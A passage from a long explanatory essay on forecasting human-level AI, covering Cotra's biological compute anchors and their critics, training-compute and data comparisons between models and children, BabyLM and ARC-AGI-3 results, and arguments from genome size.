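Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. He argued that we can learn very little from the computation a brain or evolution used about how much a machine of a different design will need. He expected somebody to find a new kind of method well before the 2050s that would make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report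 was more useful as a bound than as a prediction of how AI would arrive, because if a brain-sized network and plausible training would be enough, a better method could only bring the date forward.

Karnofsky's defence works better for the forecast as a whole than for the individual totals. An upper bound has to be an amount that would be enough, and nobody knows whether 10^34 FLOP with the methods of 2020 would produce a system that learns like a person. Cotra recognised this, so she assigned a 10 per cent probability to all six hypotheses being too low.

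Jacob Cannell thought Cotra should have compared the computation used to train a machine directly with the computation a brain does while it learns. She had instead matched a machine's running compute to a brain's, then used a scaling rule and a horizon length to estimate training compute. By his estimates, a monkey's visual cortex uses about 10^21 FLOP while learning, and a good image-recognition network from 2021 had used about the same. He estimated about 10^24 for the language areas of a human brain, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and 10^25 for a whole human brain. He argued that if Cotra's method were right, machines would still have been far from primate vision, which they had arguably already reached. He also thought that if horizon length mattered as much as she supposed, machine-learning researchers would already have found the effect in their scaling experiments.

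The comparison with vision is the best evidence for taking the lifetime total seriously, because there are both animals and trained networks that can see. But it relies on informal judgments about which network matches which animal. Cannell wrote that one system played Minecraft as well as expert people, then withdrew the claim when an organiser of a Minecraft competition objected. Vision and language also offer feedback at every moment, so Cotra, too, would expect a short horizon for them.

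When Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he thought a date in the 2050s looked much too late. He thought the report had been right that progress would come largely from more computation, and nearly right about spending and chip prices. Its main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30 per cent a year but which turned out to be closer to 200 per cent. She had relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on this than on any other part of her model. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

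Alexander reports that when John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030. Correcting one or two inputs moved the forecast by well over a decade without any change to the biological totals. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already complained that a seemingly complicated model might depend on one or two guesses. He mainly meant Moore's law, but he also questioned the figure for algorithmic progress.

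Alexander credits Yudkowsky for expecting an earlier date but sees no new paradigm so far. He allows that models improved faster after 2024, when developers began to let them do much more computation before answering. Others may reasonably count that change as the sort of surprise Yudkowsky predicted, since it produced large gains without a matching increase in training compute. Either way, the early date does not show that the totals were wrong, because Crox also got an early date while keeping the model.

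Alexander is less convincing when he calls the short-horizon hypothesis refuted. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete, for evidence that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's describes how long training must wait for feedback. Models trained mainly to predict the next token, which is about the shortest possible horizon, can now do work that takes people hours. If anything, that favours the hypothesis, because it suggests short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks. However, recent models have also had some training on longer tasks, which could explain part of this ability.

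Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Those forecasts were about what models would be able to do within the year, so they don't change the training totals in her 2020 report.

### What actual training runs have used

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of a lifetime by Cotra's figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, or 20 lifetimes. Its largest published estimate as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, or 500 lifetimes. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are estimates made from outside the companies and could be wrong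 by a factor of two or more.

Training compute for 2026 models is harder to estimate. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6 times a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch, one in the middle of 2026 would have used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Many models use far less. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, and if Mistral trained it on 20 trillion tokens, that took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six lifetimes. Newer models also don't always use more compute than older ones. Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

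Cotra's totals assume 2020 methods, so they must be reduced to account for later progress. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, it fell about 240-fold between her report and Grok 4. Her lifetime median of 10^28 becomes 4 × 10^25, and Grok 4 used twelve times that. Grok 4 did not bring economic growth of 30 per cent a year, so her central lifetime figure was probably too low, although her range extended well above it. The short-horizon median becomes 4 × 10^28, 80 times what Grok 4 used. The medium-horizon median becomes about 10^32, which effective compute would reach around the end of 2030 if it could keep growing 10.7-fold a year until then. This is close to the date Crox found.

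So machines have used hundreds of times the computation of a human upbringing without becoming transformative. One explanation is that the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is too low. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, an upbringing takes 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, far more than any training run so far. The lifetime figure also leaves out what evolution has done for a newborn. Cotra suggests that babies may start with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. If so, 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a learner that starts where a baby does, but a network that starts with random parameters would need more.

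The other explanation is that present methods waste computation. The direct evidence for this is that developers keep reaching the same results with less. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by about 3 times a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the recent rate at 16 to 60 times a year. Even at 3 times a year, a 2020 training run used hundreds of times more computation than the same result would need five years later. Some of the computation also goes into learning a far broader range of things than any one person knows, and a model that learned only what one engineer knows might need much less.

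Both explanations are probably partly true, but only the waste has been measured. Nobody has found a way to express a baby's head start in FLOP. Until somebody does, the gap between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP cannot show how much less computation training could need.

### Twenty years of training for each year of work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a competent 20-year-old engineer has used about 20 times as much computation growing up as in a year of work. He cites Karnofsky's estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". He finds this difference funny and has no great explanation for it.

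For a language model, the ratio depends on the amount of training data and not on the size of the network. Training takes 6ND FLOP, and each token the finished model handles takes 2N. A model that works at ten tokens a second handles about 3.2 × 10^8 tokens in a year, so

training ÷ one year of running = 6ND ÷ (2N × 3.2 × 10^8) = 3D ÷ (3.2 × 10^8).

The ratio is about 2,900 for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 140,000 for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 19 million for the brain-sized network trained on 2 × 10^15 tokens. Karnofsky's figure is higher still, as one would expect if feedback took longer than one token to arrive. Cotra's medians imply a ratio of about 30 million for the short horizon and 100 billion for the medium one. Existing models are therefore much closer to the human ratio than the forecasts for transformative AI are, but their ratio is moving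 further from the human one as developers use more data.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people have large brains but very little training. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a learner with as many parameters as a person has synapses should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about six million years at ten tokens a second. Our ancestors died long before they could have trained for that long. Companies can give a smaller model far more training than any animal could get in its lifetime, and a smaller model also costs them less each time somebody uses it.

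Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He doesn't believe the brain's memory is nearly large enough for the explanation to work. He also notes that people's skills tend to level off, which is odd if they are so short of training, though changes with age make this evidence hard to interpret. And he sees little reason to expect a rule about language models to hold for the cortex, which probably learns differently.

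Byrnes's point about memory is not enough for his argument. If the brain holds only the equivalent of 40 billion parameters, as his first estimate implies, the rule would call for 8 × 10^11 tokens. At ten tokens a second, that would take 2,500 years, still more than a hundred times as long as a childhood. A smaller memory removes most of the millions of years, but a difference in how people learn, or in how much information they take in each second, must explain the rest. Byrnes's third objection is therefore the important one, and it implies that a machine that learned the way the brain does could do without most of the training that language models need.

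If machines could achieve a ratio of 20, training would take little computation. Twenty years at Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what was used to train GPT-3. A thousand gaming cards at full speed could do it in nine days. Cannell also expects training to take about a thousand cards, but because of memory rather than arithmetic. Anyone who found the method could then train such a system without a large data centre. Byrnes thinks the ratio matters little to governments that want to control the technology, because people who obtained a trained system could adapt it to new purposes with far less computation than it took to train.

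### Whether learning from data is intractable

All these estimates assume that a reasonable amount of training would work. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues deny this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to have proved mathematically that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data.

In one thought experiment, an engineer can draw as many examples as she likes, each showing a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to produce a program of limited length that behaves as a person would, but it only has to do so noticeably more often than a program that guesses. A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A running time that doubles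 with each added bit of input fails this test and soon becomes too long for any computer.

The proof then uses the problem of deciding, from a source of examples, whether some short program fits all of them or no short program does appreciably better than chance. This problem is known to be NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems. Almost every expert believes no such solutions exist. If the engineer had a tractable learning method, she could run it on examples from the hard problem. If some short program fit them all, her method would find one that beat guessing, and she could check this on fresh examples. If no short program did appreciably better than chance, the check would fail. She would then have a fast way to solve the hard problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method can't exist.

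Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), points out that van Rooij and colleagues assume without justification that human behaviour can be as hard to learn as the worst sources of examples in the hard problem. Their proof needs this assumption because the hard problem allows examples from almost any source, including ones that nobody could tell from noise without the key, while the engineer's method has to work only on examples of human behaviour. To repair the proof, Guerzhoy argues, somebody would have to define "human-like" with mathematical precision. They would also have to account for the preference of any actual learning method for some kinds of pattern over others, which may suit human behaviour well.

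Sudoku shows why the step matters. Solving Sudoku on grids of any size is hard in the same sense, yet a phone solves a newspaper puzzle instantly. The proof also uses no facts about people, so if it were sound, the same steps would show that no machine could learn from examples to play chess or translate French better than by guessing, but machines have learned to do both.

Guerzhoy's objection invalidates the proof but does not show that human-like behaviour is easy to learn. Even a repaired proof would describe only how training time grows as problems get larger. It would not give the computation needed for a system of a particular size, so it could not establish whether training takes 10^24 or 10^41 FLOP.

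## How much data learning takes

The computation in a training run rises in proportion to the number of tokens the network reads, so a machine that learned from as little language as a person does would need much less computation to train. Home recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) suggest that a child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Researchers who compare children with language models usually round this up to 100 million.

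Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a common figure for English, that is 2.7 × 10^13 words, and

2.7 × 10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 270,000.

Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 300,000 years to get through it.

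A twelve-year-old is a low standard for a system that has to write software or review papers. An adult who reads for two hours a day adds about 220 million words in twenty years, and may have taken in 400 million by their mid-thirties. That lowers the ratio to about 70,000. Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and dialects and far more facts than any one person knows, so some of its training text covered things that no person tries to learn, but neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap.

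### What children see

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks that counting words leaves out most of a child's data. By his reckoning a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have delivered about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (2 × 10^6) bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

Qwen3's training tokens, at about 3 bytes each, total 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, so by this count the child has received as much data as the model.

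The rate itself is reasonable. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10^7 bits per second, or 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes. But a byte of visual data usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for ten seconds receives at least 20 megabytes and learns almost nothing after the first. The retina removes some of the repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, but it can't remove the repetition that comes from seeing the same few rooms for years.

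LeCun accepts that vision is redundant and considers this an advantage, because a learner that trains by predicting what it will see next needs data with some predictable structure. This is a good reason to expect children to learn how objects move and fall by watching them, but it does not justify comparing totals in bytes, because a child who looked at a wall for longer would take in more bytes without necessarily learning more.

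Children born blind receive none of this data. They often say their first words some months late, but they go on to speak fluently and can enter most professions. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, studied a blind girl who learned to use words for seeing. When they told her to "look up", she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces up. She had worked out that for her, looking meant exploring by hand. Blind children show that human intelligence can develop without 10^14 bytes through the eyes, but because they still have touch, hearing and the experience of moving about, their development doesn't prove that a machine could learn everything from text.

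Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second for human behaviour comes to about 70 megabytes over 16,000 hours. That is less than a millionth of the visual data LeCun counts, which makes the visual total look even less relevant. The comparison is limited, because a visual system might use the whole stream to tune its edge detectors without changing the rate of behaviour. But Landauer's memory experiments also gave a rate of only about 2 bits per second, so most of the stream probably either goes into perception or leaves no trace. A robot would need much of that perception, while a machine that works with documents would need less. Its training text would still be tens of thousands of times what an educated adult has read and heard.

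### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how good a language model can get with a developmentally realistic amount of text. One track allows 100 million words and another only 10 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model may go through the text at most ten times, but that the rules of these tracks don't limit computation. Only some of the text is what a child would hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the developmentally plausible share of the 2023 text at 39 per cent, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

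These models learn grammar well. Charpentier and Samuel's GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. A test called BLiMP presents pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and scores a model on how often it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT scored about 86 per cent after training on 100 million words, and 81 per cent after 10 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89 per cent of the time.

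Models trained on as much language as a child receives learn much less about the world than about grammar. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of physical objects, social relations and the like, the larger version of GPT-BERT scored about 58 per cent, where guessing would score 50. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats EWoK as a noisier test than BLiMP, so a difference of a few points means little, but 58 is far below what any adult would score. The ratio of 270,000 therefore does not measure the data needed for grammar, which a model can mostly learn from a child's amount of language. Models use the extra text to learn facts, common sense and reasoning.

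Hu and colleagues (2024), reporting that year's results, found that scores rose strongly with the computation an entry used, even though the amount of text was fixed. Another track supplied images along with text, and no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. This is discouraging for anyone who expects vision to make up for missing words, although captioned still images are a poor substitute for years of moving around and handling objects.

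Edman and Fraser won the 10-million-word track in 2025 with a model trained to fill in hidden words. Their method adjusted which words it hid as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether the methods depend on peculiarities of English.

Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's real experience by training a model on recordings from a head camera that one boy in Australia wore now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of footage they used cover about 1 per cent of his waking life and contain 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks, mostly by his parents. Training adjusted the model's internal codes so that the codes for a frame and for the words spoken at that moment became more alike, while those for frames and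 words from different moments became less alike.

They then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four frames to choose from. Over 22 everyday words it was right about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored about 67 per cent on the same test, probably because a toddler's wobbly footage looks so little like web photographs. On pictures of unfamiliar examples of objects against a white background, the model trained on the child's footage scored only about 35 per cent. So simple association can match a few dozen nouns to the right sights from very little data, but it generalises poorly, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" will recognise one almost anywhere. The model also had an easier task than the boy in one respect, because it received written words while he had to pick them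 out of speech.

### Using computation in place of data

Hu and colleagues' finding suggests that a developer with plenty of chips but little text can make up for the shortage with more computation. The simplest way is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that each further pass helps less.

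Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far computation can make up for limited data if computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the BabyLM allowance, and measured each model by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the text and larger networks soon stopped helping. The networks began to memorise the training text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

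A known remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that the network keeps only what the data repeatedly support. Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger networks were always better, and the loss closely followed the formula

loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so 3.43 is the best that a single network of any size could do by this method.

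They got below 3.43 with an ensemble, training several networks separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order, so each may learn patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks beat the predicted limit for a single infinitely large network.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data the ordinary method would need |
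|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, limit for one network | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Strong weight decay, limit for many large networks | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The fall in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.8 times as much probability on average. The 5.17-fold data saving in the last row is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. If each network made 16 passes through the data, as their rule for tuning ensembles implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 400 times as much as one pass by a single 300-million-parameter network.

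The finished system need not be so large. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained one small network on a mixture of the generated and original text. The small network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the computation to run. Surprisingly, a network trained partly on the output of another network of the same size outperformed that network.

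They also tried the methods on a model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on general text, to improve its mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. Around half the improvement came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which weren't used for the single model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using an ensemble.

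These savings are real, but even the extrapolated one is much smaller than 270,000. Kim and colleagues expect that saving to stay about the same with more text, based on experiments that stopped at 1.6 billion tokens. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* addresses the same problem with networks that apply the same layers several times, which increases computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

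Developers also have models write new training text. For its Kimi K2 model (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on the same factual texts ten times with training once on each of ten reworded versions. The model trained on the rewordings answered about 29 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly, and the one trained on the repeated originals about 24 per cent. The rewordings contained no new facts but made the existing ones easier to learn, presumably because the model could no longer rely on memorising particular sentences.

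Practice on problems with checkable answers can teach a model things that nobody has written down. The model attempts a mathematical problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek (2025) applied this to a model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model had already been trained on almost 15 trillion tokens, so practice supplemented that training rather than replacing it. Practice works best where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much easier for proofs or software than for diagnoses or business plans.

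### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate accounts for poor-quality text and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

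A rough calculation gives a similar date. Kim and colleagues cite annual growth of 3 per cent in web text and fourfold growth in training computation. If a developer keeps tokens proportional to parameters, four times the computation allows twice as many of each. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and doubling that every year gives 288 trillion in 2028. To make models cheaper to run, many developers train small ones on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual recommendation, so they use text faster than this.

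The supply of text began to constrain developers well before they could have used all of it, because there is much less high-quality text than text overall. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that this kind of training would end because "we have but one internet". Websites were also barring automated collection of their text. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used collection had done so within about a year. Developers responded mainly with the substitutes above. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, for example, included text that earlier Qwen models had written or extracted from scanned documents.

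Progress continued after good text became scarce, so human-level machines probably do not have to wait for more of it. But the substitutes help with some skills more than others. Training on reworded text helps a model absorb what people have already recorded, and practice helps where a program can grade the work. For skills that people do not write about in detail and cannot easily score, such as calming a frightened patient, a machine may have to learn as people do, from a small amount of its own experience.

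### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet, designs tests of this ability. The foundation states on its website that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when a system matches the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from books is of little help.

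The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

(actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the machine needed)^2.

If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores (0.1)^2, or 1 per cent. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Time spent thinking between moves does not affect the score, so the test measures how much experience a learner needs but not how much computation it uses.

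When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A machine that completed only the introductory level of a five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 per cent on that game, so the models of the time had hardly begun to learn the games. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September under the same standard conditions.

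Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had already found with GPT-5.6 Sol that such memory features made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness. Forgetting therefore explains some of the apparent slow learning in the early scores.

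Zeng and colleagues got about 99 per cent from models older than Astra by having them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Their figure is not comparable with Astra's because they scored their own runs, used the easier public games, and kept the better of two results where the first was low. Still, it suggests that the earlier models had more of the necessary ability than their official scores implied.

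ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 per cent) succeeded. A typical person given all the games would fail many of them. The efficiency standard for each level is also based only on people who finished that level.

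By that standard Astra learned faster than people. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models that understand how a game works generally play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient even after they could finish the games. Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is therefore probably due more to levels it never worked out than to levels it completed inefficiently.

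Other companies soon caught up. By November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. If those models used their makers' memory features, their scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9, not its 62.7. Smaller models remained far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the previous version of the test, which consists of puzzles with worked examples, but 2.55 per cent on the games.

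### Whether slow training rules out general intelligence

Some sceptics argue that present training methods cannot produce general intelligence, because general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience. They often cite AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft and by one count practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is more than 2,500 times as long as a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. More data and computation made up for this slow learning in StarCraft, but the sceptics say they can't do so in general. Therapists and negotiators work in private, so there is no large collection of examples to train on. Most jobs also keep changing, and a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person would always be out of date.

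The premise about what jobs require is sound, but the argument also depends on a mistaken assumption, that a system which took a long time to train will also be slow to learn each new thing afterwards. Cotra had already described how training might produce a network that is itself a good learner, and Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly clear example. Its training surely used far more data than any person receives, but it then learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. Those people had also had a long preparation, through decades of life and the evolution that came before.

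Astra may have practised on similar games. Developers can generate millions of puzzles and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something like this happened with earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used those versions' numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention it. For the new version, the designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so a model can't succeed just by rehearsing the public games. But Astra could still have had general practice at working out the rules of small games, and if its ability comes from that, it may not extend to other kinds of work.

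Fast learning was also expensive. Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they finished. The cheapest run with the second harness still cost over $300 a game. Here too, Astra used computation in place of experience, since it could reason at length before each move.

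The games are also much simpler than a job. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a definite way to win. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Everything Astra learned about a game fitted into its notes and the record of its reasoning, while its parameters stayed the same. A person starting a new job learns for months, and much of what they learn changes how they see a problem before they begin to reason about it. Good notes may be a poor substitute for that kind of learning, so the sceptics could still be right about it. To find out, researchers would have to give a system and a group of beginners the same unfamiliar work for several months and compare how much each improved.

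## How much has to be built in before learning starts

The people who learned ARC Prize's games in a few minutes drew on evolution and decades of experience. To make a machine learn from as little experience, a designer may have to build in some equivalent of what a newborn inherits. Turing hoped his child machine would need very little of this, and arguments from the size of the human genome give him some support. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took the opposite view, and his team spent four decades writing common sense into a machine by hand.

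### What fits in a genome

Human DNA consists of about 3.1 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which gives

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Only part of this concerns the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with a complete list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of where 10^14 connections lead would take

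10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strength of every connection. A nematode worm's genome, by contrast, has more than enough room for its wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the worm's genome at about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes only 302^2, or about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome could therefore list all its wiring, but a human genome can only contain rules for growing it. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

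The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for a much smaller number than 775 megabytes. In a calculation he presented in 2010, Kurzweil compressed the genome to about 50 million bytes by removing repetition, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The biologist P. Z. Myers quotes a press report of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil gave 23 million bytes for the useful part of the whole genome, which is less than Microsoft Word takes up.

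Kurzweil's compression estimate is doubtful. He points to repeated sequences such as Alu, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times, but the copies have accumulated different mutations, and lossless compression has to record every difference. Programs designed for DNA typically compress the human genome to about 1.6 bits per base pair, or some 600 megabytes. A figure nearer to Kurzweil's is easier to defend on the grounds that most of the genome could probably change without much effect on the brain. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved only about a tenth of it, or 80 megabytes.

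### Whether the genome is a design

Myers rejected the whole argument because he denies that the genome contains the brain's design. In his account, it contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists needed experiments, not just the sequence, to learn that RHEB activates one protein complex, inhibits another, and so helps control how cells multiply. Growing a brain in software from the genome would also require simulating the chemistry of development.

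Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome's size only to argue that the brain's design is simpler than people think, and that he had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from the genome. Myers (2010) answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it. The number of transistors in an Intel processor, for instance, doesn't measure how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it.

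The processor is a good comparison for an adult brain because software comes from outside the chip, just as most of what a person knows comes from outside the genome. So 775 megabytes does not limit what an adult can know. But Kurzweil was only describing the brain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurologist's essay on the dispute, objects that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language.

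This is a strong objection to treating the genome as a blueprint, but a much weaker one to using the genome's size to limit how much can be built in. Children develop working vision in both deserts and cities, so vision can't need very specific input, and a machine could get something similar from a camera. Chemistry also supplies a great deal that the genome leaves out. Proteins fold in a cell without any computation, whereas simulating the folding would take an enormous amount of it. But the same chemistry operates in chimpanzees, so it contains nothing specific to learning to talk. Whatever is both inborn and specific to human brains has to come almost entirely through DNA.

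Kurzweil also supported his argument by saying that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex is similarly repetitive. Myers replied that each pyramidal neuron in the cortex is unique, in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. Some of these differences surely matter, because they record what a person has learned. But identical twins have the same genome and differ in the details of their wiring, and both can think, so a newborn can't need one exact pattern of wiring.

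The size of the genome therefore gives a reasonable upper limit on the length of the inborn design. It is a poor measure of how complex the design is below that limit, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. It also does not limit how much computation it takes to find the design or to grow a brain from it.

A short program can take a huge amount of computation to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but trying every possible key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 10^13 years. Evolution had an easier search, because a slightly better brain may lead to slightly more offspring, while a nearly correct key is useless. It still took what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals", and Cotra estimated that their nervous systems performed 10^41 FLOP. A software company could type a million lines of code in a year or two, but it would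 first have to work out which lines to write.

### What animals can do at birth

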